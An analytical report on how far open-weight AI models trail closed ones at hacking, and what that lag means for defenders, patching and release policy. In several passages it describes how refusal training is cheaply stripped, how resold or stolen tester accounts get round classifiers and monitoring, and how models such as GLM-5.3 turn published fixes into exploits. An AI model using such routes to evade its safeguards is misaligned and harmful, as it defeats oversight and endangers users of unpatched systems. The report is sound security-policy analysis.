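Storing each parameter less precisely reduces the memory a model needs. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, which halves the memory, and still reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to customers.

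An attacker also needs someone who can set the model up properly, since poor settings can ruin its performance, as they did in the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3. But the model's publisher and hosting companies have good reason to explain to honest users how to run it well. Setup problems probably delay attackers by days or weeks after a release, and by less once one of them has shared a working setup.

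### Models that fit on a home computer

Most people cannot run K3 at home. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 57 billion parameters at K3's precision, or a fiftieth of K3. But smaller models are improving too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. In late November 2026, Epoch's list of its research on open-weight models had no newer estimate for home hardware.

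If the finding still holds, a gaming computer in December 2026 can run a model about as good as the best closed models of December 2025, such as GPT-5.2. By about April 2027, it would be able to run one at the level of Claude Mythos Preview. An attacker would then not need a hosting company or a cloud account, and export controls on data-centre chips would make no difference.

General ability is an uncertain guide to hacking ability, though. As DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 got smaller, they kept most of its score on easier maths but lost much more on hard questions, and writing exploits is hard. Long attacks also require the model to keep track of a lot of text, which takes up some of the same 32 gigabytes of memory. A year is therefore a reasonable estimate for general skills but may be too short for a long attack on a network.

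### What attackers are doing with these models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blames widely available attack software, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software, which NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) calls agentic offensive frameworks, lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. Security professionals originally built such tools for authorised tests. The most prominent in November was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

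According to the NCSC, these attackers work faster than people without such tools, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and can operate cheaply on a large scale. But they exploit no new kinds of weakness, and the tools give the typical attacker no new capability. Their attacks are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

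This account supports the idea that cheap access currently matters more to attackers than access to the newest skills. It is much weaker evidence about open weights, because NCSC groups open models with resold access and doesn't say how many attackers used each. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but NCSC did not attribute the rise to that model, and attackers who use familiar weaknesses don't need its ability to write exploits.

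The evidence is recent. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that Britain could soon face an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). Three weeks later, NCSC reported the marked rise. These statements are compatible if attackers are using AI for intrusions that some of them would have attempted anyway.

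Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month since its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. The Donweb blog post *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* reports his argument and adds that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. So the model was capable enough to be dangerous, and the lack of known attacks deserves some weight. But a month is short, and nobody is well placed to attribute attacks to the model. Nobody has usage records for a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server, of the kind Anthropic has for Claude, and investigators may find traces of the attack software without learning which model directed it.

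The public record may therefore overrepresent attackers who use closed models. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, by Saxe, notes that Anthropic has already documented attackers who used AI agents to carry out much of an intrusion, including what Anthropic described as the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Saxe argues that criminal groups are seldom held back by any single task, and that private agents could help them with many tasks at once. On that argument, GLM-5.2's competence at all the routine work and the fact that nobody could monitor its use mattered more than how far it trailed Mythos at writing exploits.

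### Getting strong AI without waiting for open weights

Attackers who use Claude, or buy access from a reseller, don't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. An attacker can use a capability as soon as the first available route opens:

delay = the smallest of A, T and L + S.

A is the time until the attacker gets useful help through a closed service, T is the time until someone steals the weights and passes them on, and L is the lag until an open-weight model has the capability. S is the time needed to set up that model and remove its refusals.

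For exploit writing at roughly the level of Claude Mythos Preview, L was about 143 days, from Anthropic's announcement of the model to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. An attacker who could defeat the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model of similar ability, could have started 63 days after the announcement. Someone who took over an account at an organisation with early access to Mythos Preview could in principle have started almost immediately. These are the earliest possible dates. Fasano and colleagues' simple attacks did not work on Claude, so for many attackers A was probably longer than L + S.

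Resold access hides attackers from the developer, who sees only the reseller's account, and lets them move to another reseller after a ban. But every request still passes through the developer's classifiers. The people accused of distilling Claude used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which shows how much access a determined group can get, but most of their requests were probably ordinary ones that no classifier would block. Requests for exploits are easier to notice. Resellers therefore bring the effective lag close to zero for work that looks innocent, such as writing code or translating messages to victims, and shorten it less for work that is obviously an attack.

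Some accounts also have fewer safeguards. CAISI tested versions of closed models with some safeguards switched off, and anyone who stole a tester's login could do much more with it than with an ordinary customer's account. Developers can limit this risk by giving out few such accounts and monitoring them closely.

Stolen weights would remove the lag for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief published them. A thief could take a model before its developer announces it. A theft during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview would have put attackers ahead of nearly all defenders. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and might have to write the software for it, because the developer would not have prepared the files for outsiders. A government intelligence service could probably get the chips and write the software.

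## What a lead of a few months lets defenders do

Defenders can use only part of the lag. They can't start looking for flaws with the closed model until they have access to it and have set it up, and a flaw stays dangerous until the fix is installed on the affected computers.

### How long the window is

The preparation window is the period in which a defender has a capability before attackers can get it without safeguards. If L is the lag, and a is the time from the closed model's announcement until the defender is using it, the window is

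W = L − a.

For writing exploits at roughly the level of Claude Mythos Preview, L was about 143 days, from 7 April 2026 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August. Defenders got very different shares of those days:

| Defender | Earliest access | a | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 initial partners of Project Glasswing | 7 April | 0 days | 143 days |
| About 150 organisations that joined later | 2 June | 56 days | 87 days |
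| Customers of Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 days | 80 days |

These windows are upper limits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations that joined in June first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A company that then needed a month to connect the model to its code had 30 fewer days to use it. Fable 5's safeguards can interfere with legitimate security work, and the US government suspended access to the model for a time in June.

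A longer lag would help the latecomers most, relative to the time they had. With a lag of seven months, the upper end of AISI's estimate for hacking, the June group would have had about five months instead of less than three.

Within those few months, someone has to find a flaw, check that it is real and tell the software's developers. The developers then have to write and release a fix, and users have to install it.

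### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing because it judged that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It chose partners whose software many others depend on, including Cisco and Microsoft. The June group covered more than 15 countries and added industries such as power, water and healthcare.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired, because companies often fix their own software without announcing it.

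Mozilla is an exception. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had contained 22 fixes for flaws found with the older Claude Opus 4.6. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

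Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public tally for flaws of all grades, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
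| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says that human checking limits how fast it can report flaws, and that maintainers are overloaded too. Some maintainers asked it to slow down.

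#### Disagreement over the results

The security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), using the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the figure of 629 also covers flaws whose maintainers released a fix without necessarily answering Anthropic's report. That makes 629 the better count of repairs, though it still leaves out everything the partners fixed in their own products.

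VulnCheck's complaint about quality is harder to answer. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he had worked through 34 by early November. Nineteen of those described no vulnerability, and six described minor ones. Anthropic had sent many of its reports to maintainers who asked for them before a human had checked the findings, so a low success rate is not surprising. But every false report takes up a volunteer's time during the window.

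VulnCheck has also tracked 442 published flaws that credit Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very useful to attackers. But a successful head start would also keep the number low, because the purpose of repairing flaws early is to prevent attackers from exploiting them. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain its sharp tone but doesn't make its counts wrong.

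#### What was finished before GLM-5.3 arrived

Anthropic updated its ledger around the start of September, within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The ledger then listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). It misses many fixes, so maintainers had probably repaired a few hundred open-source flaws before attackers could download a model nearly as good at exploiting them.

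The window also closed sooner than Anthropic had expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months later, although it still completed fewer full exploits than the best closed models.

### How long a fix takes to reach users

Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Installing the patch can take much longer. Infosecurity magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to the ratings company Moody's, even flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch.

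Two weeks and three months add up to about 104 days. An initial Glasswing partner with a 143-day window would have had about 39 days left to find the flaw, check it and report it. The organisations that joined in June had 87 days, so they would have missed the deadline by about 17 days even if they had found the flaw on their first day.

The best-run software is patched much faster. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, offers a patch to 90% of devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). Firefox downloads updates automatically and needs only a browser restart to apply them.

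Most organisations have reasons to patch more slowly. IT teams often test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out. Xiao and colleagues add that industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance dates, or software that only the manufacturer can update. A lead of five months may give their owners only one chance to install a patch, or none.

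The usual disclosure period can also outlast a lead of a few months. People who find a flaw usually keep the details private for 90 days while the developers work on a fix. If a Glasswing partner had reported a flaw on day 60, that period would have ended a week after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic plans to cut the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter period pushes developers to work faster but gives volunteers less time to write fixes.

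### How a published fix helps attackers

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix, then attack everyone who hasn't updated yet. This used to take weeks of expert work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. It also built eight from 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code, for an average of about $2,000 each. Anthropic ran these tests on its own closed model, so few attackers could use this capability at the time.

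#### Epoch AI's test with GLM-5.3

Epoch AI's October study showed that an open-weight model could do similar work. In the study, GLM-5.3 attacked six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. On the day a new version of Firefox comes out, the public code may already contain fixes for flaws that version still has, although Mozilla describes the fixes there as ordinary improvements.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the information that was public on its release day, then told it to look for fixes that had not shipped yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, reports that the model then picked out the security fixes and chose which flaws to attack without further help. It was trying to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's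 computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use the page to steal saved passwords or login cookies.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against every version that was current between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The time for which a user is exposed is therefore roughly

exposure = time from publication of the fix to installation − time needed to build the exploit.

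For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between a fix's publication and its release was 19 days. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have had 17 days to use it. Firefox now ships updates every week, which would cut those 17 days to about five if every fix went out in the next update. GLM-5.3 got through all six versions released in 40 days, even though that is close to a weekly pace. An organisation that takes three months to install a patch is exposed for nearly all of that time.

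Publishing a fix can therefore leave organisations that are slow to install it worse off. Leaving flaws unfixed would not protect them either, since GLM-5.3 can look for unpublished flaws. Against the most recent Firefox versions, it needed an unpublished flaw as well as a published fix. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment, so $1,000 is only the cost of each attack once everything is ready. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about as much spending, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed there. They make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

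They advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla already keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the code.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

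In October 2026, attackers and defenders raced to exploit or patch two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, were of a kind that lets an attacker run code on a server remotely. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide rush to install patches.

Researchers had found the PHP2Shell flaws with the help of AI, but word leaked early and defenders got no head start. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October. PHP's developers released the fixes four days later, and mass attempts followed shortly afterwards. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

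Some organisations protected themselves by restricting access to their services. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*), and Japanese banks went offline. This works for any organisation, however slowly it patches, but only for as long as it can turn customers away.

The outcome was milder than many had feared. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had left open,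 but no mass exploitation.

On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls, attacked targets in four countries, and entered a network with ties to the US government. In early December, Irei was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The evidence can't settle this, because either fast patching or flaws that were hard to exploit would have kept the number of victims down.

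The PHP case also had a cause that better AI wouldn't have removed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers already knew of the problem. They still hadn't fixed it after two years, which is far longer than any recent estimate of the open-weight lag.

### Who can use a head start

A lead of a few months helps most when a defender owns the code, has staff to repair it and can push updates to users. Companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7 and a tool that Anthropic released in the spring. Anthropic attributes much of that speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The best argument for giving a few important software makers early access is that their repairs protect many people, about 200 million in the case of Mozilla's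 Firefox.

Most defenders are in a worse position. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June. The weights of GLM-5.3 may have given small security teams their first chance to use such a model without a company's permission. When Z.ai announced the model, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen.

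Open-weight models find flaws that need fixing. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios, but that count doesn't show how many have been fixed. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic criticised Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, but they also accept that the model's skills can help defenders.

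Defenders who wait for open weights get no head start, because attackers get the model on the same day. Hospitals and power companies also can't patch as fast as attackers move. Attackers already exploit software flaws within hours of disclosure. Digital Today cites two cases from Google's M-Trends 2026 report, one in which they took 20 hours and one in which they took less than 10.

Organisations that can't patch within weeks can still use the lead to add protections that don't depend on a particular patch. Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. None of these requires access to a closed model, so the organisations that Project Glasswing left out could have started adding them in April.

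Biological defences take longer than software repairs. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials received authorisation in December 2020, an exceptionally fast 11 months or so after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, now aims for 100 days, but manufacturers still have to make the doses and health services have to give them. Developers also need to know which pathogen an attacker will choose, and early access to a better model doesn't reveal that. Stockpiles of masks and antiviral drugs partly avoid this problem, but governments have to buy them before an outbreak, and a lead of 143 days might cover little more than the ordering and the first deliveries.

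## Whether a lag of this size makes denial feasible

People who want to deny attackers unrestricted AI can have three aims. They may want attackers never to obtain a certain capability, such as writing exploits as well as Claude Mythos Preview does. They may only want attackers to obtain it some months after defenders. Or they may accept that attackers will eventually get every capability, and try to keep them behind the best closed models at every date. A lag of four to ten months rules out keeping a capability from attackers permanently, but it delays them, and it keeps them behind the best closed models as long as those models keep improving.

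### A timeline for the three aims

Suppose closed models reach a new level of hacking skill every six months, and open-weight models reach the same level either four or ten months later.

| Level of skill | Closed models reach it | Open weights, four-month lag | Open weights, ten-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 10 |
| B | Month 6 | Month 10 | Month 16 |
| C | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 22 |

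Permanent denial fails in both columns. The longer lag delays attackers' access to level A from month 4 to month 10, but they then keep it because nobody can recall published weights.

Delaying attackers works in both columns, and the delay lasts as long as the lag. Its value depends on what defenders get done in those four or ten months.

If closed models improve every six months, attackers who rely on open-weight models with a ten-month lag are always behind the frontier. With a four-month lag, they draw level in month 4 and stay level until the next closed model arrives in month 6. They are level again from month 10 to month 12, so they match the frontier a third of the time. A lag of L months keeps attackers behind at all times only if closed models improve at least once every L months. Closed developers have recently released improvements more often than every four months, so open-weight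 models have seldom drawn level.

A lead over attackers may also fail to protect anyone. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target applies to the best models of the moment, which only a few companies can afford to train. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to keep a particular skill, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, out of the wrong hands. Misuse is mostly a fixed-capability problem, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

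Keeping a fixed level of AI capability from attackers gets harder every year, because the cost of reaching a level that someone has already reached falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

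Some people reply that the frontier is still what matters, because defenders can use the best model against attacks by any weaker one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. It works best for software that updates itself, like Firefox. It helps much less at a hospital that has to wait for a fixed maintenance date to install a patch, because the hospital stays exposed until then, even if an excellent model found the flaw.

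### What a useful delay requires

#### Every capable developer has to withhold its weights

Clark observes that most AI policy ideas assume a few companies run closed models, so governments can ask those companies for filters or identity checks. That assumption fails as soon as one capable company publishes its weights.

Suppose five developers can reach a dangerous level, and each has a 90% chance of withholding its model. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withhold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that they all do so at three such levels in a row is about 21%. Five is a realistic number, since Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral and Amazon all published the weights of leading models in 2026, but 90% is a generous estimate of the chance that each would withhold.

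The decisions aren't independent, however, because one government can influence several companies at once. China's government has so far favoured publication. In a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". According to The Next Web, Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI. But the Homeland Security Committee also cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

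Such a restriction would probably lengthen the lag more than anything the US government has tried. On 3 December the best American open-weight model was nearly three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, Kimi's weights would stay in circulation, and the lag would grow by a day every day until a developer outside China released a better open-weight model.

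The United States and China could also agree to hold back the most dangerous capabilities, since criminals and terrorists threaten both countries. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* introduces essays by American and Chinese experts on whether such cooperation is feasible. The experts belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Such talks can prepare an agreement, but they don't bind Z.ai or Moonshot.

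#### Defenders have to finish before the weights appear

A typical patch takes about 104 days to write and install. A defender with access to the closed model from the start therefore has 18 days to find the flaw if open models lag by four months, and 200 days if they lag by ten. Organisations that joined Project Glasswing eight weeks after it began would have 144 days with a ten-month lag, but with a four-month lag they would be 38 days short even if they found the flaw at once.

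For an organisation that patches at the usual speed, whether the lag makes denial feasible depends on which end of the range of estimates is right. The evidence on hacking favours the shorter end, since the ten-month estimate comes from tests of general ability.

Defenders also have to keep repeating this work, because better models find flaws that earlier ones missed and companies keep writing new software. If models reach a new level of skill every six months and each round of repairs takes five months, defenders have only a month to spare.

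#### The models already in circulation have to be too weak

Withholding the next model doesn't stop an attacker from using GLM-5.3. If models that anyone can already download are enough for serious harm, denial can only prevent the harm from getting worse.

Open-weight models are probably good enough for ordinary intrusions. The attackers whom Britain's NCSC described in November exploit familiar weaknesses. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for AI penetration testing (simulated break-ins that find weaknesses), powered by a DeepSeek model. CAISI had rated another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, the most capable at hacking, so the attacker apparently didn't need the best one.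 But DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the case doesn't establish that the attacker needed published weights.

Some attackers use mostly closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI to plan attacks, and that most of the models they use are closed.

A published model can also become more dangerous after its release. Toner worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. This is plausible because GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2 and got its extra skill from two months of further post-training, which someone else with enough computing power could in principle have done. An assessment on release day therefore can't establish that a model will stay too weak to matter.

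Delay may help more against biological attacks. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that such an attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that nobody learns from a text. But the delay may already be running out. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote of its Deep Research system that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If open-weight models followed ten months behind in biology, they reached that point around the end of 2025. This is only a guess, because the published lags cover general ability and hacking.

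### The case for adapting

Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to indefinitely deny terrorists AI they could use for catastrophic attacks. The proposal relies on tracking advanced chips, guarding weights against theft and building safeguards into models. She agrees that attackers will try to use such AI and that society is not ready, but thinks a serious attempt at permanent denial would be ineffective and invasive.

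Her alternative is to treat the lag as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer is longer than the lag because it starts with a clear forecast of the capability, which can come before any model has it. If defenders can foresee a capability f months before a closed model reaches it, then

buffer = f + L,

where L is the lag. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. A public warning on that first day would have stretched the 143-day lag in exploit writing to a buffer of 185 days, without any change to who could use the model.

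Governments and companies can therefore lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can delay open release, which Toner supports in a limited form, or they can forecast better, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. A forecast helps organisations that will never get early access to a closed model to prepare by training staff, planning for recovery after a large attack or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner offers these measures as a sketch and adds that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

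In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given degree. Most existing strategies instead try to influence which AI systems companies build and how far those systems spread. The researchers warn that this becomes less feasible as more companies become able to build advanced AI, and that it also obstructs beneficial uses. They call for adaptation to complement these strategies, but do not claim that it can replace them.

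Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that denial can delay attackers' access by at most a few months, because open-weight models and access to closed services keep the public close to the frontier. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, then require licences for access to closed ones, and perhaps control the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan also think denial is brittle because it depends on one barrier. A single discovery that makes training cheaper could break that barrier, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

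They offer two precedents. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up, and encryption now protects online banking. Automated tools have also outperformed people at finding software flaws for years, and defenders gained because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems.

Neither precedent settles the case of GLM-5.3. Encryption mainly protects its users, whereas an exploit-writing model helps attackers and defenders alike. The older tools found flaws, but people still had to work out how to exploit them, and GLM-5.3 can often do that too. Access to one's own code also helps software companies much more than the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves consider badly defended. They expect a rough transition, and recall that 15-year-olds could take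 down leading shopping sites with early internet attacks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central to managing AI risks.

The weakness of this position is that somebody has to do the adapting. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming, and that restrictions look attractive partly because the president can impose them without Congress. If governments don't pay for the work, hospitals will be no better prepared when these models spread than they were before. Denial has the same problem, because if nobody uses the delay to fix anything, it only postpones the attacks.

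Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough. She is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Her argument also doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which people have no comparable experience of adapting to.

All of these writers accept some delay, and Toner notes that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a year or two of delay rather than a permanent ban. The practical dispute is about how much freedom to give up for each extra month of delay.

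### The case for restricting release

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI bases the case for restriction on harm. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," he told TechCrunch, according to The Next Web. Risk depends on what a model refuses to do as well as on its skill, and hospitals adapt more slowly than the gangs that attack them.

On this argument, restriction is worthwhile even if the capability gets out later, since hospitals need whatever extra time they can get. But that extra time may be short when several companies can build similar models. If Z.ai holds back a model and another company publishes an equivalent a month later, hospitals gain only a month.

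The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee wrote on 20 November that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to "remain safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They relied on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. They added that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

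The committee's example of five months is within the range of four to seven that AISI published in July, so it doesn't show that the lag has collapsed. The committee's more important point is that nobody should have called six months safe. Typical patching takes more than three months, so a six-month lag leaves an ordinary organisation little time to spare, even with early access.

The committee's remedies address a different problem, its fear that the United States will come to depend on Chinese AI as it did on Huawei and ZTE equipment. In its report, the committee notes that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks, years after a 2012 warning. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committee's 12 recommendations. These would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive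 infrastructure, require companies to list the AI components in their products, and set up an American open-weight AI initiative.

These rules would constrain American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which the committee investigated, but a ransomware gang would ignore them. A successful American initiative would also add another publisher of strong weights, making it less likely that all capable developers withhold their weights. The committee does want the government to share threat information and strengthen defences, which is closer to adaptation.

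Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models "potentially present a higher risk", Semafor reports, but the safety tests he proposes would apply to all powerful models. Such tests could delay a dangerous open release without banning open weights in general, though they would have to cover Chinese companies to be of much use.

### The case for openness

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, defends open models by describing people whom commercial services neglect. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that leaves control of the recordings with the people who supplied them. In East Africa, a model that runs on a phone diagnoses disease in cassava plants for farmers who have no signal. None of them asked a company for permission, and Krikorian compares the situation with the early web, when one company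 tried to control how everyone reached it.

A restriction on only the most dangerous models would not affect any of these projects, since a model small enough for a phone is far from the frontier. It would affect more of the people who use the most capable open models. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Companies that chose a leading open-weight model for its price would have to pay more or accept an older model.

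The case for openness is stronger on security grounds. Z.ai's argument that small security teams need good tools too has some merit, because Project Glasswing left nearly all of them out. Users can also lose access to closed models. This happened with Fable and Mythos in June, and it did not affect attackers running open-weight models.

Supporters of restriction reply that vetted access can serve defenders without serving attackers. Z.ai, for example, gave security partners GLM-5.3 before releasing it to the public. But there are hundreds of thousands of organisations to vet, and most may wait a few months for their turn. Until vetting gets much faster, some defenders will get a strong model only when attackers do.

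Hugging Face's argument that one defence can stop many attacks also depends on speed, since the defence has to reach other organisations before the attackers do.

### What governments and developers have done about release

#### Z.ai's delay

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, until 28 August. According to the German article *GLM-5.3*, the company said the model had become better at finding flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. The model card describes hacking skills that developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, so it was probably surprised by how much this also helped the model exploit them.

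A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as the reason for delaying weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training remains when someone runs their own copy of the model, and it did not hold up well in Anthropic's tests.

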